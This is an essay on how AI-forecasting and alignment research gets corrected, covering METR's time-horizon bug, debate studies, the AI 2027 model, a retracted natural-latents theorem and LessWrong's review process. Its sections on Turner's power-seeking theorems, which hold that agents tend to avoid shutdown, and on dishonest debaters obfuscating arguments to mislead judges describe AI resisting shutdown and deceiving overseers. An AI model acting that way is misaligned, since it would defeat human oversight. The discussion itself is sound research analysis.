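The values h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 roughly match METR's corrected results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. With these values, (4/12)^0.6 is about 0.52 for a four-hour task, so the predicted chance of success is 1/1.52, or 66%. The 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

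### The penalty that flattened the curves

METR meant to choose the values of h and β that made the observed successes and failures most likely. Until 3 March 2026 its code did something slightly different, as Alexander Barry explains in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). It looked for the largest value of

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results, and the second term penalises steep slopes. Statisticians often add a penalty like this, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow. METR fixed the problem by raising C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

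For a strong model, a shallower curve means a longer 50% horizon. Such a model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours, so its results mostly determine the part of the curve above 50%. Suppose the curve still passes through 66% success at four hours, but its slope, β, falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The curve then doesn't reach 50% until about 15 hours, while the 80% horizon shortens from about 70 minutes to 56. A weak model fails most tasks, so its results determine the part of the curve below 50%, and flattening the curve tends to shorten its 50% horizon. The penalty must therefore have made progress between weak and strong models look a little faster than it was.

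On 20 February, METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. It later corrected this to 11 hours 59 minutes, a drop of about 17%. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a blog post by a METR employee, reports both estimates in round numbers and gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range much larger than the correction.

Barry doesn't say who noticed the mistake. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so an outsider could have found it. One analyst had already refitted the data with a different statistical model in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. METR researchers joined the discussion underneath, but nobody there mentioned the penalty.

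The analyst had also written that METR's 80% horizon describes tasks of average difficulty for their length. A METR researcher replied that it comes closer to describing a task picked at random, which gives a shorter horizon because some tasks are unusually hard. The analyst agreed in the comments that the original statement was wrong, but left it in the post.

### Choices that matter more than the mistake

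Finding one mistake made Barry look for others. He found many reasonable ways to do the calculation, and several of them change the result for Opus 4.6 by more than the mistake did:

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Original, with the penalty | about 14.5 hours |
| Corrected | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Corrected, ignoring failures on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 hours |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
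| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The third calculation gives the model a better record but, strangely, a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so even a few failures make it a poor fit, and the fitted curve is shallower. Without these failures, the curve can be steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

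Using the same slope for every model may well be the better method. Barry repeatedly left out a group of similar tasks and fitted each kind of curve to the rest, and the curves with a shared slope best predicted the results he had left out.

The adjustment for errors in the human times is much less certain. People take very different amounts of time on the same task, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. Barry added extra errors to the data, saw how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon for data without errors. In his simulations, errors about as large as those he thinks are already present sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

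The drop on private tasks was almost entirely due to Opus 4.6 doing very well on a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

METR corrected only the penalty and did not adopt these alternatives, most of which stay within its confidence intervals. One of the main researchers behind the method had already written in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (January 2026) that many people overstated the precision of its measurements.

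### Where the old figure survived

METR recalculated the values on its live chart. In a single line of the page's update log, METR mentions "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements" but doesn't say how much any value changed. Barry's note gives the size of the effect and the reason for it.

Some other websites use the new figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes the values on its *METR Time Horizons* page directly from METR, and by late March its value for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence uses 12 hours in the text and explains the earlier estimate in a footnote.

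MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, got the correction backwards. Its article *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%* says that the penalty had made the best models' horizons too short, and that using one slope for every model would lengthen them by about 35%. METR found that the penalty had made them too long, and in Barry's analysis a shared slope shortens Opus 4.6's horizon by about 30%. MindStudio attributes its account to an interview with David Rein, a co-author of the original paper, and spells METR as "Meter" throughout. Someone may have misheard or misread the explanation.

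### Wrong results and outdated ones

A result is wrong if a correct analysis of the same data would give a different answer, as happened with the 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. An outdated result can still accurately describe what the researchers measured, but the world or the measuring method has since changed.

Time horizons have also changed for this second reason. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 48 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The models had not changed, and the new tasks did not correct a mistake in the old calculation. Months later, the FAQ on METR's live page still gave the old figure for GPT-5.

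*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. That figure was fair for those years, but growth has since been faster, so it is a poor guide to the current rate.

METR's research on coding assistants has aged in a similar way. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomized controlled trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The trial randomly assigned when they could use AI tools, so a difference in working time should come from the tools. The developers took 19% longer with them. METR summarised this on its home page in the present tense, as "AI makes them slower", although the tools dated from early 2025.

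METR then ran a follow-up study. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, states that newer models seemed to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure by how much. Some developers had declined to take part or had withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many also ran AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

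Leaving out tasks that AI speeds up makes the measured time saving too small. For example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so the true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the remaining seven take six hours with AI instead of seven, and the measured saving is only 14%. METR concluded that the real speed-up was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

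METR did not withdraw the 2025 result and still reports that the earlier tools slowed developers down. The same bias could have somewhat affected the first trial if developers were already holding back the work that suited AI best, but it becomes a bigger problem as the tools improve and people become less willing to work without them.

### A bug in a study of debate

The correction of a 2024 study of debate began with a forum comment. Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two systems argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. In consultancy, a single system tries to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both methods at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker language models to judge stronger ones.

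In earlier studies, researchers assigned debaters and consultants an answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also tried "open" versions, in which a system chose its own answer. An open consultant misleads the judge only when it chooses a wrong answer, whereas a consultant assigned a wrong answer misleads the judge by design.

The paper appeared on arXiv on 5 July 2024, and Kenton and colleagues presented it on the Alignment Forum three days later. After a reader commented on the results, Zachary Kenton, the first author, thanked the reader for prompting the team to look for bugs. He promised to update both the paper and the post, and later reported that he had added new plots for open debate and open consultancy to the post. The revised paper appeared on arXiv on 12 July, four days after the forum post.

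Kenton still defended treating the judge's choice as the final answer in open consultancy, even though the consultant had picked its own answer. The team wanted to know what feedback a consultant would receive if developers used the judge's decisions to train it, so the judge's choice was the relevant one.

On arXiv, a note beside the revised paper lists a "minor correction" to one figure, a new comparison of open and assigned consultancy, and an added reference, without mentioning a bug or the reader's comment. Like Roger's warning about bugs in the code for contrast-consistent search, the note doesn't explain what went wrong in the program. The comparison between the open versions remained in the conference paper, where Kenton and colleagues report that judges were convinced of a wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy. The correction doesn't affect the theoretical problems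 with debate, which don't depend on these plots.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

Errors in a forecasting model are harder to confirm, because nobody can yet compare its main prediction with what happened. AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI development accelerates sharply within a few years. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, wrote it and supported its dates with a simulation that relied on METR's time horizons continuing to grow.

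In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal criticized the simulation at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). titotal described the simulation as fairly simple, with only about 300 lines of code. Much of the criticism concerned the simulation's use of superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before.

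Such a curve can reach infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months, whether it started at one minute or one day. A forecaster who assumes this kind of growth has largely assumed that very capable AI will arrive soon, so the assumption needs strong support.

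Other readers had also been suspicious. One blogger (*The practical value of flawed models*) had experimented with the code and set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero, but missed several of the other problems that titotal found.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures team released a new version of the model on 8 June, 11 days before the critique came out. titotal had written most of the critique by then, and judged that the new version dealt with some of the objections but that most still stood. Lifland also checked the critique for errors before publication, and titotal described the team as open to criticism and generally helpful.

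Lifland conceded that the model was imperfect, but he still thought it the "least bad" one available and gave it more weight than any other in his own view of when advanced AI would arrive. He argued that publishing even a badly flawed model shows people where a forecast comes from and lets others, such as titotal, criticize it in detail. titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical justification, or to have passed tests against existing data, before anyone based decisions on it. Lifland's argument is a good reason to publish a model, but it only weakly supports relying on the model's dates, because even the best model available can be too poor to act on.

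METR's data neither justify the AI Futures team's assumption about growth nor rule it out. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the data, including an exponential and two that came out superexponential. All four matched the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. In one example, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the predicted arrival of a 125-year time horizon by about 1.7 years. The analysis used the results of individual tasks, so METR's mistaken penalty did not affect it.

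In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, another blogger welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The blogger also objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title, since readers would have understood without it that titotal disagreed. The AI Futures team has since produced another forecasting model, and a METR researcher published a simplified version of it in February 2026.

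### A forecast revised ten months early

On 14 January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence published a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After METR published its first result for Opus 4.6 the following month, the blog's author decided that these numbers were much too low.

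Most of the error came from the choice of trend. The author started from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon and assumed the long-run rate of about two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours. The author then added a little in case growth had sped up. The same calculation gives about 43 hours at the faster rate since 2024, which was already available in METR's original paper, and 54 hours at the rate for 2025 alone. The author also counted from the start of January, although Opus 4.5 came out in late November, which left out more than a month of growth.

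The new guess was over 100 hours. The author gave more weight to Opus 4.6's results on individual tasks than to METR's overall figure, and didn't take that figure literally, so the guess didn't depend on whether the figure was 14.5 hours or 12. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once.

METR's chart may be unable to show whether the new guess was better. Since May 2026, it has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

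## Withdrawn theorems and abandoned research agendas

METR corrected its time horizons by rerunning a calculation on data it already had. Much alignment research can't be corrected this way because it consists of proofs, arguments about how future systems might behave, and judgements about which work is worth pursuing. Proofs are the easiest of these to revise, since a single counterexample refutes a theorem.

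### A false step in a theorem about shared concepts

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell work on natural latents, a mathematical account of concepts that different minds can share. A latent here is any quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. *Natural Latents*, a post from September 2025, gives the temperature of a gas as an example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature (redundancy). Once you know the temperature, knowing the detailed state of one chunk barely helps you predict a distant one (mediation). A latent that meets both conditions is natural. If two agents make the same predictions and one of them uses a natural latent, that latent is a function of whatever latents the other uses to explain the same observations. This result would help people find their own concepts inside an AI system.

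Natural latents can be deterministic or stochastic. Either chunk alone nearly determines the value of a deterministic latent. A stochastic one may also contain random noise that neither chunk reveals, as long as the second chunk adds almost no information about the latent beyond what the first provides. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does, with an error not much larger. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof.

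That August they published a proof of their own. One step of it appeared separately, when Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, considered two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. They assumed that once you know either observation, the other adds at most a small amount of information, ε, about the latent:

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε

They then replaced Λ with a new latent, Λ′, drawn at random using only what X₂ implies about Λ. Since X₁ plays no part in the draw, it adds nothing about Λ′ to what X₂ already tells you. The theorem was that the other condition gets at most nine times worse:

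I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁) ≤ 9ε

Their proof had three steps. First, they diluted the latent, keeping its value with probability p and otherwise replacing it with a blank. This multiplies every error by p, so if the theorem failed anywhere, it would also fail for arbitrarily small errors, and only tiny errors needed checking. Second, they replaced the errors, which are KL divergences and awkward to combine, with an approximation. For two nearly equal distributions, the KL divergence is about twice the square of the Hellinger distance, and the Hellinger distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of the distances through intermediate ones. Third, they got from one distribution to another in three steps of at most √(ε/2) each. The total distance is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of that is 9ε.

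Jeremy Gillen commented early on that the dilution felt like magic and that he was "kinda suspicious of it". He and Alfred Harwood went through the proof hoping to improve on the 9. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they report that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure of it.

The approximation works only if the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome is close to 1, and dilution doesn't change that ratio. If two distributions give an outcome probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, diluting both a thousandfold gives 0.001% and 0.0001%. The difference almost vanishes, but one probability is still ten times the other. At that ratio, the true KL divergence is about 1.5 times the approximation, however far the dilution goes. At a ratio of 1,000 it is about three times the approximation, and this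 factor keeps growing without limit as the ratio increases.

In October 2025 Gillen and Harwood reported the flaw in the comments under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, with a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. Both pairs of researchers had seen such cases in numerical searches and mistaken them for rounding errors. Either Gillen or Harwood had spent a full day looking for the fault in his code. Exact arithmetic showed that the cases were real, and further work produced examples in which the error grows without limit, so replacing the 9 in the theorem with a larger number would not save it.

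Wentworth and Lorell posted updates as they checked the report. At first they thought the flaw might not be fatal, but they soon became more than 80% confident that it was "fundamental and fatal" for a large part of their theory. The main proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, depended on the false step, and they had expected to base nearly all their later work on the subject on that proof. They added notices to that post and to *Natural Latents*. The theorem about translating concepts between agents has its own proof and still stood, but they could no longer say that restricting it to deterministic latents lost nothing.

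Lorell published a repaired version of the resampling theorem at the end of October. It measures errors by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, so an extreme ratio between two probabilities can't produce an unlimited error. The square root of the divergence behaves like a distance, so the argument by hops works without approximation. If the original redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂, the new one is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². When both equal ε, this is 9ε again, though in different units. Lorell acknowledged that he and Wentworth still needed a better reason for choosing this measure than that the proof worked.

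Lorell did not prove the main theorem until August 2026, after spending about a month getting language models to write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof uses the original KL measure and shows that the best deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. He declined to write it out in prose. Readers soon lowered the constant to 96, and the true value is probably much smaller, since Harwood and Gillen's searches had found no ratio above about 1.82 and a later search reached about 1.95. Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, but one reader had independently written a formal version of the conjecture and confirmed that the proof established that version too.

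### Turner's theorem and its readers

Alex Turner changed his mind about his best-known paper, but not because of an error in the mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at NeurIPS in 2021) formalizes an old argument in AI safety that a system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help with most goals. A reward function gives each outcome a score, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns the highest possible score. The paper shows that in many environments where an agent can see everything relevant, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids being shut down.

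A small example shows where the word "most" comes from. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The shutdown outcome has the highest reward in 6 of them, so an optimal agent stays on in the other 18. Staying on is usually optimal because it leads to more outcomes and the outcomes are interchangeable in this count, even if the agent has no desire for power or survival.

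Using the theorem to forecast the behavior of real AI systems requires at least two assumptions that aren't part of it. One is that training produces a system that acts optimally for its reward function. The other is that the rewards developers choose resemble a random selection from all possible ones, when in fact developers choose them for a purpose. According to the conclusion of a later version of the paper, learned policies are rarely optimal and the results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. When a critic attacked the work on the forum, Turner replied that he either strongly disagreed with the criticisms or thought they were aimed at claims he hadn't made. The critic answered that the paper still didn't seem to support Turner's claim that most of the environments people think about have the right symmetries.

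He later became more critical himself, and now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment because readers may mistake a result about them for a prediction about trained systems. He has updated the paper. Turner and Tadepalli point out in the abstract of a 2022 successor, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". Developers use rewards to adjust a network's behaviour during training, and the trained network may repeat behaviour that earned reward then without working out what would earn the most in a new situation.

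The successor replaces optimality with retargetability, which means roughly that changing the agent's goal changes which outcome it brings about. In the example, if an assignment of rewards leads a retargetable agent to shut down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the three other outcomes makes the agent pursue that outcome instead. Each assignment that leads to shutdown therefore has three counterparts in which the agent stays on. The ratio is still three to one, but the agent no longer has to be optimal. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that shuts down regardless of the rewards, because that agent is not retargetable.

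Turner thinks this version is more likely to apply to real training, and it covers some kinds of learned policy. It still counts possible goals without estimating which ones developers will choose. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, examines how much these theorems support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. The title suggests that he finds their support limited.

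Turner withdrew an interpretation of the theorem, but not the theorem itself. This is harder to do cleanly than withdrawing a false proof, because people can still correctly cite the paper for its theorem, and its title seems to support those who cite it as evidence that trained systems will seek power.

### Arguments with errors nobody can find

Debate, the proposal to have two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, ran into a theoretical difficulty well before Kenton's team fixed the bug in its debate experiment. The paper that introduced debate had proved that a judge with little computing power could in principle settle a very large class of problems. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano later extended this to problems whose full solutions would be exponentially long, by letting each debater cross-examine a copy of its opponent. But both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing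 power.

Debate is meant to handle such long arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation, while a version that people could follow would be far too long to write out. The debaters therefore split the claim into smaller claims, pick a disputed one, and split that, continuing until they reach a step simple enough for the judge to check. This works only if the honest debater knows at each split which part contains the mistake.

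*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of debate in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters used tricks such as giving evasive answers or changing the sense of a word partway through. The team changed the rules to stop these tricks, but it had no answer to what it called obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater builds a long case that contains a fatal error and neither side knows where the error is.

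A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument fairly easily. They pick a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if their answer were wrong. They assert the claim, argue that their answer follows from it, and defend it in the same way with further claims. After many rounds, they have either arrived at something true or collected enough false claims to support almost anything. They don't know which claims are false, so cross-examination can't make them reveal it.

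Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factorised, to illustrate the problem. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. A standard test shows that the number does have factors, so at least one of these claims is false. But the honest debater can't always tell which. If they could, they could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, which would take more computing power than anyone has. The dishonest debater can meanwhile say that the proof behind the test must contain a mistake somewhere. The researchers didn't think a judge would fall for this example, because the proof is easily seen to be much simpler than the factorisation. They found the obfuscated physics arguments harder to recognise.

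Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A judge who checked ten steps at random would find the error 1% of the time. Another argument might be honest, with 1,000 correct steps, and face an opponent who claims that one of them must be wrong. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a debater who says it is sound, another who says it has a flaw somewhere, and ten steps that are almost certainly correct.

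With enough time to check every step, the judge could tell the two apart, but then a debate would be unnecessary, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments for someone to check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that can be verified with that much computing. These may include conclusions that an unaided person couldn't check, but Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions couldn't be verified this way.

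The two researchers didn't prove that the problem was insoluble or claim to be the first to notice it. Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best strategy in a debate might require too much computing. The researchers newly observed that ordinary people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose. They based this on a small set of physics questions, but the method doesn't depend on physics. They suggested looking for restricted kinds of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for reasons to trust what a model has learned without having it argue each case.

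In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side no longer has to locate the error. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these smaller claims and has to show that its assigned probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

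In a simplified case, a dishonest prover offers 100 claims that must all be true for its conclusion to follow, and one of them is false. The estimator can't tell which, so it gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are treated as independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is too low to establish the conclusion. The prover would have to show that some of the estimates are too low, but it can't locate the error either.

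An honest prover can have the same problem. If it offers 100 true claims that the estimator can't confirm, the estimator may also rate each at 99%, and the prover's correct conclusion fails too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that true conclusions have stable arguments, which still hold when the estimates are slightly off. A conclusion that needs only most of 100 independent pieces of evidence would easily meet this condition. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

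Under the protocol, obfuscation no longer helps a false claim win, but some true claims may lose because no one can find a stable argument for them. Nobody knows how often that would happen on questions people care about. The proof that false claims lose also assumes that an efficient estimator exists, and training might not produce one. One researcher who admired the mathematics wrote that it should not much change anyone's opinion on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for such methods. The same researcher found the paper's title, which referred to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it.

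### MIRI gives up on unpublished work

Barnes and Christiano explained what had gone wrong in enough detail for others to work on the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) revealed much less in 2020, when it announced that its main research push since 2017 had largely failed. MIRI had hoped to find new foundations for AI, so that developers could build systems easier to understand than today's neural networks. It had kept most of the work private, partly because it worried that the results might help people build powerful AI before anyone could make it safe.

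MIRI's announcement was valuable because no one else could have made it. Outsiders had never seen the research, so they could not test it the way Gillen and Harwood could test and refute a published proof. MIRI could have moved its staff to other projects without saying so, and its donors might have gone on believing that the work was promising.

MIRI's report that its approach had failed told other researchers little about the approach itself. Suppose an outsider had given the approach a 20% chance of being workable. If a serious three-year attempt at a workable approach would succeed half the time, the failure lowers that estimate to about 11%. If it would succeed only one time in ten, the estimate falls only to about 18%. To choose between these figures, the outsider would need to know what MIRI tried, how many people worked on it and how close they came. Without seeing the research, outsiders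 also can't tell whether MIRI hit an obstacle that would stop anyone or just ran out of ideas.

By the standard that applies to experiments, MIRI abandoned an agenda rather than reporting a negative result. Redwood's update on its injury classifier was also inconclusive, but it gave enough detail for another team to avoid the same problems. A team repeating MIRI's attempt would have to discover for itself which approaches fail. Withholding the details may have been justified if MIRI was right that they could be dangerous, but outsiders can't judge that either.

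### What had MIRI claimed about human values?

A revision is even harder when people disagree about what the original claim was. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should have changed their minds about value specification, the problem of stating what people want in a form that a machine can pursue. They had long described this problem as a major difficulty, but GPT-4, released by OpenAI that year, could judge everyday situations much as a sensible person would. Barnett thought this was good news that MIRI's earlier writing had not led people to expect, and that its researchers should say so.

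The MIRI researchers who answered him said he had misread them. They had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to understand what people want. They thought the hard part was making it act on that understanding, and that a chatbot giving sensible answers to moral questions doesn't show that anyone can do this.

Barnett's point was narrower than the reply suggests. A robot told to clear the kitchen table might throw away a child's homework for different reasons. It may not have known that homework matters. Its builders may have been unable to write down everything that matters, and so gave it a goal that mentioned only the table. Or it may have known that the family would be upset, but training had made it care only about empty tables. Someone could describe any of these as a failure to give the machine human values.

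GPT-4 is strong evidence that AI systems need not remain ignorant of ordinary human preferences. It also makes the goal easier to write down, which was Barnett's main concern, because developers can ask a language model to score a proposed action instead of listing everything that matters. This is real progress, but the scores would also have to stay sensible when a powerful system searches for actions that score well. Redwood's injury classifier, a much weaker model, failed under that kind of search. GPT-4's judgements are also hardly any evidence about whether a robot that understands human preferences would care about them.

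Barnett had a good case against anyone who had said that people would be unable to give a machine a usable standard of human values, but a weak one against anyone who had worried only about the machine's motivation. MIRI's researchers had discussed the subject for many years in essays, talks and thought experiments that didn't always distinguish between these problems, and each side could find passages that supported its reading.

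Wentworth and Lorell had stated an inequality with the constant 9 in it, so a single example in which the error grew more than tenfold disproved it. The claim that "value specification is hard" is less precise. It leaves open for whom it is hard, by when, and how good a machine's judgement would have to be to prove the claim wrong. Readers of the old essays therefore can't easily tell whether a researcher who now concedes the point ever held that view, or whether one who refuses to concede has quietly changed theirs. A dated prediction would have helped, for example that no AI system would match a panel of people at judging the side effects of household plans before a given year. Researchers could then have tested GPT-4 on that task, and both sides could have argued about the result instead of how to interpret the essays.

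## Whether informal publishing encourages self-correction

Most of the revisions described so far appeared on a forum or a blog. Most alignment claims also appear there first, so corrections would be concentrated there even if the format made no difference. Informal publishing may still have encouraged some of the revisions, because an author can correct a post in an afternoon.

### Results too small for a paper

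Conference reviewers expect a paper to contain something new and substantial, which many failed experiments don't, but forums have no such requirement. In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a progress update on the Alignment Forum, a set of short write-ups that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper", including replications and negative results. The team took the idea from the monthly updates posted by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, and reported how well several of Anthropic's suggestions had worked.

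Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an extra term in the loss meant to bring dead latents back into use. Dead latents are units of a sparse autoencoder that have stopped responding to any text. DeepMind's team normally reset them during training, and found that ghost grads worked less well. Multiplying the extra term by the share of latents that were dead made it competitive with resetting, but the team still saw no compelling reason to switch. The team also tried ideas from Anthropic's next monthly update and adopted only one, a change to a training setting that sometimes helped and otherwise made no difference.

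The team also reported two failed attempts to study sparse autoencoders on small artificial models. In one, it could not compress the models as it needed to, and in the other, the model was too simple to stand in for a language model. Few conferences would accept any of these findings as a paper, but the findings could save another team from repeating the work.

The DeepMind researchers expected some of the update to be wrong. They asked readers to treat it like an idea a colleague shares at a lab meeting, not as research "we're willing to stake our reputation on". This makes it easier to publish failures and admit mistakes. It can also weaken the pressure to correct errors, since an author who has warned that some unspecified results are wrong loses little when a reader finds one. The team reduced this problem by stating, where it could, how confident it was in each result and why.

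### The same project on a forum and in a paper

Three of the projects discussed earlier appeared both on a forum and as a paper, so the same authors can be compared in both settings. Redwood admitted on the forum, but not in its paper, that its injury classifier had missed the original goal. Burns explained the limits of his results on contrast-consistent search (CCS) in a forum post, and Kenton's team credited a forum comment that its arXiv note doesn't mention.

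The forum version was more candid each time. A researcher who later reviewed Burns's work for LessWrong called the post much more nuanced than the paper and wished more academics would write such posts. Papers have less room, and their authors may fear that reviewers will reject a paper for a weakness it admits, although that explanation is a guess. These three projects are also a poor sample of alignment research because they are known for their corrections.

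Comments help only if someone with the right knowledge reads the post closely. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, describe feedback on forums, preprints and technical reports as "extremely uneven and illegible" and say that only the most popular work can count on deep expert review. They have a reason to stress the weaknesses of forums, since they are offering an alternative, but the history of the theorem on natural latents supports their claim. Gillen and Harwood found its fatal flaw because they happened to want a better constant. Nobody had assigned them to check the proof, and if another problem had interested them more, the flaw might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

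### LessWrong's annual review

Since November 2019, LessWrong has held an annual review in which users reconsider the posts of an earlier year. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review of posts from 2024, argues that the site needs some way to check whether posts that once excited people still make sense. Experiments can't settle most of the questions that LessWrong's users discuss, so bad ideas are less likely to fail in an obvious way. The post's author admits to being one of the LessWrong team's more sceptical members about whether the review is worth the effort.

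The review has three phases:

- Preliminary voting. Any post from the year is eligible, and those with at least two positive votes go forward.
- Discussion. For about four weeks, users write reviews of the posts. A post that nobody reviews drops out.
- Final voting. Over two weeks, users vote for or against the remaining posts, and the website makes them at least skim the reviews first.

Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10, and strength 9, the strongest, uses 45. The 500 points are enough for 11 votes of strength 9 or 50 of strength 4, so voters have to choose which posts they care most about. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* asked reviewers whether a post makes accurate claims, how they know, and whether they could test any part of it.

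Most LessWrong posts receive no reviews in the site's annual review. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that users published 5,330 posts in 2022 and reviewed 168 of them, or about 3%. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that 196 of 4,826 posts (4%) received at least one review and that 363 people voted. To encourage good reviews of the 2022 posts, LessWrong announced prizes of $50 to $200 for 31 reviews.

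### Whether the review changes anyone's mind

The post whose standing changed most clearly is "Simulators", a 2022 essay. It argues that a language model such as GPT is less like an agent with a goal than like a simulator that can produce many different characters. RobertM (2023), in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, listed it third in the preliminary results, but it came 15th in the final vote.

Reviewers in the Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)* disagreed considerably about the essay. In a self-review, its author said that it mostly makes obvious and uncontroversial points, and that people who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it. Another reviewer also found it obvious at first but came to value having a name for the idea. A third reviewer, apparently discussing the same essay, called the core thesis wrong and complained that many people had drawn confident but mistaken conclusions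 from it.

These reviews may have caused the drop, since voters had to look at them. A different mix of voters in the final round could also have changed the order, but the other six posts in the preliminary top seven all finished in the top nine. Something specific to "Simulators" probably changed people's votes, and the reviews are the most obvious candidate. The essay still did well, finishing 15th out of 161 posts with a positive score.

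Ben Pace wrote in *2018 Review*, the announcement of the first results, that several reviews of the 2018 posts had "substantially changed my mind about many topics and ideas". Only 59 of the 430 eligible voters took part that year.

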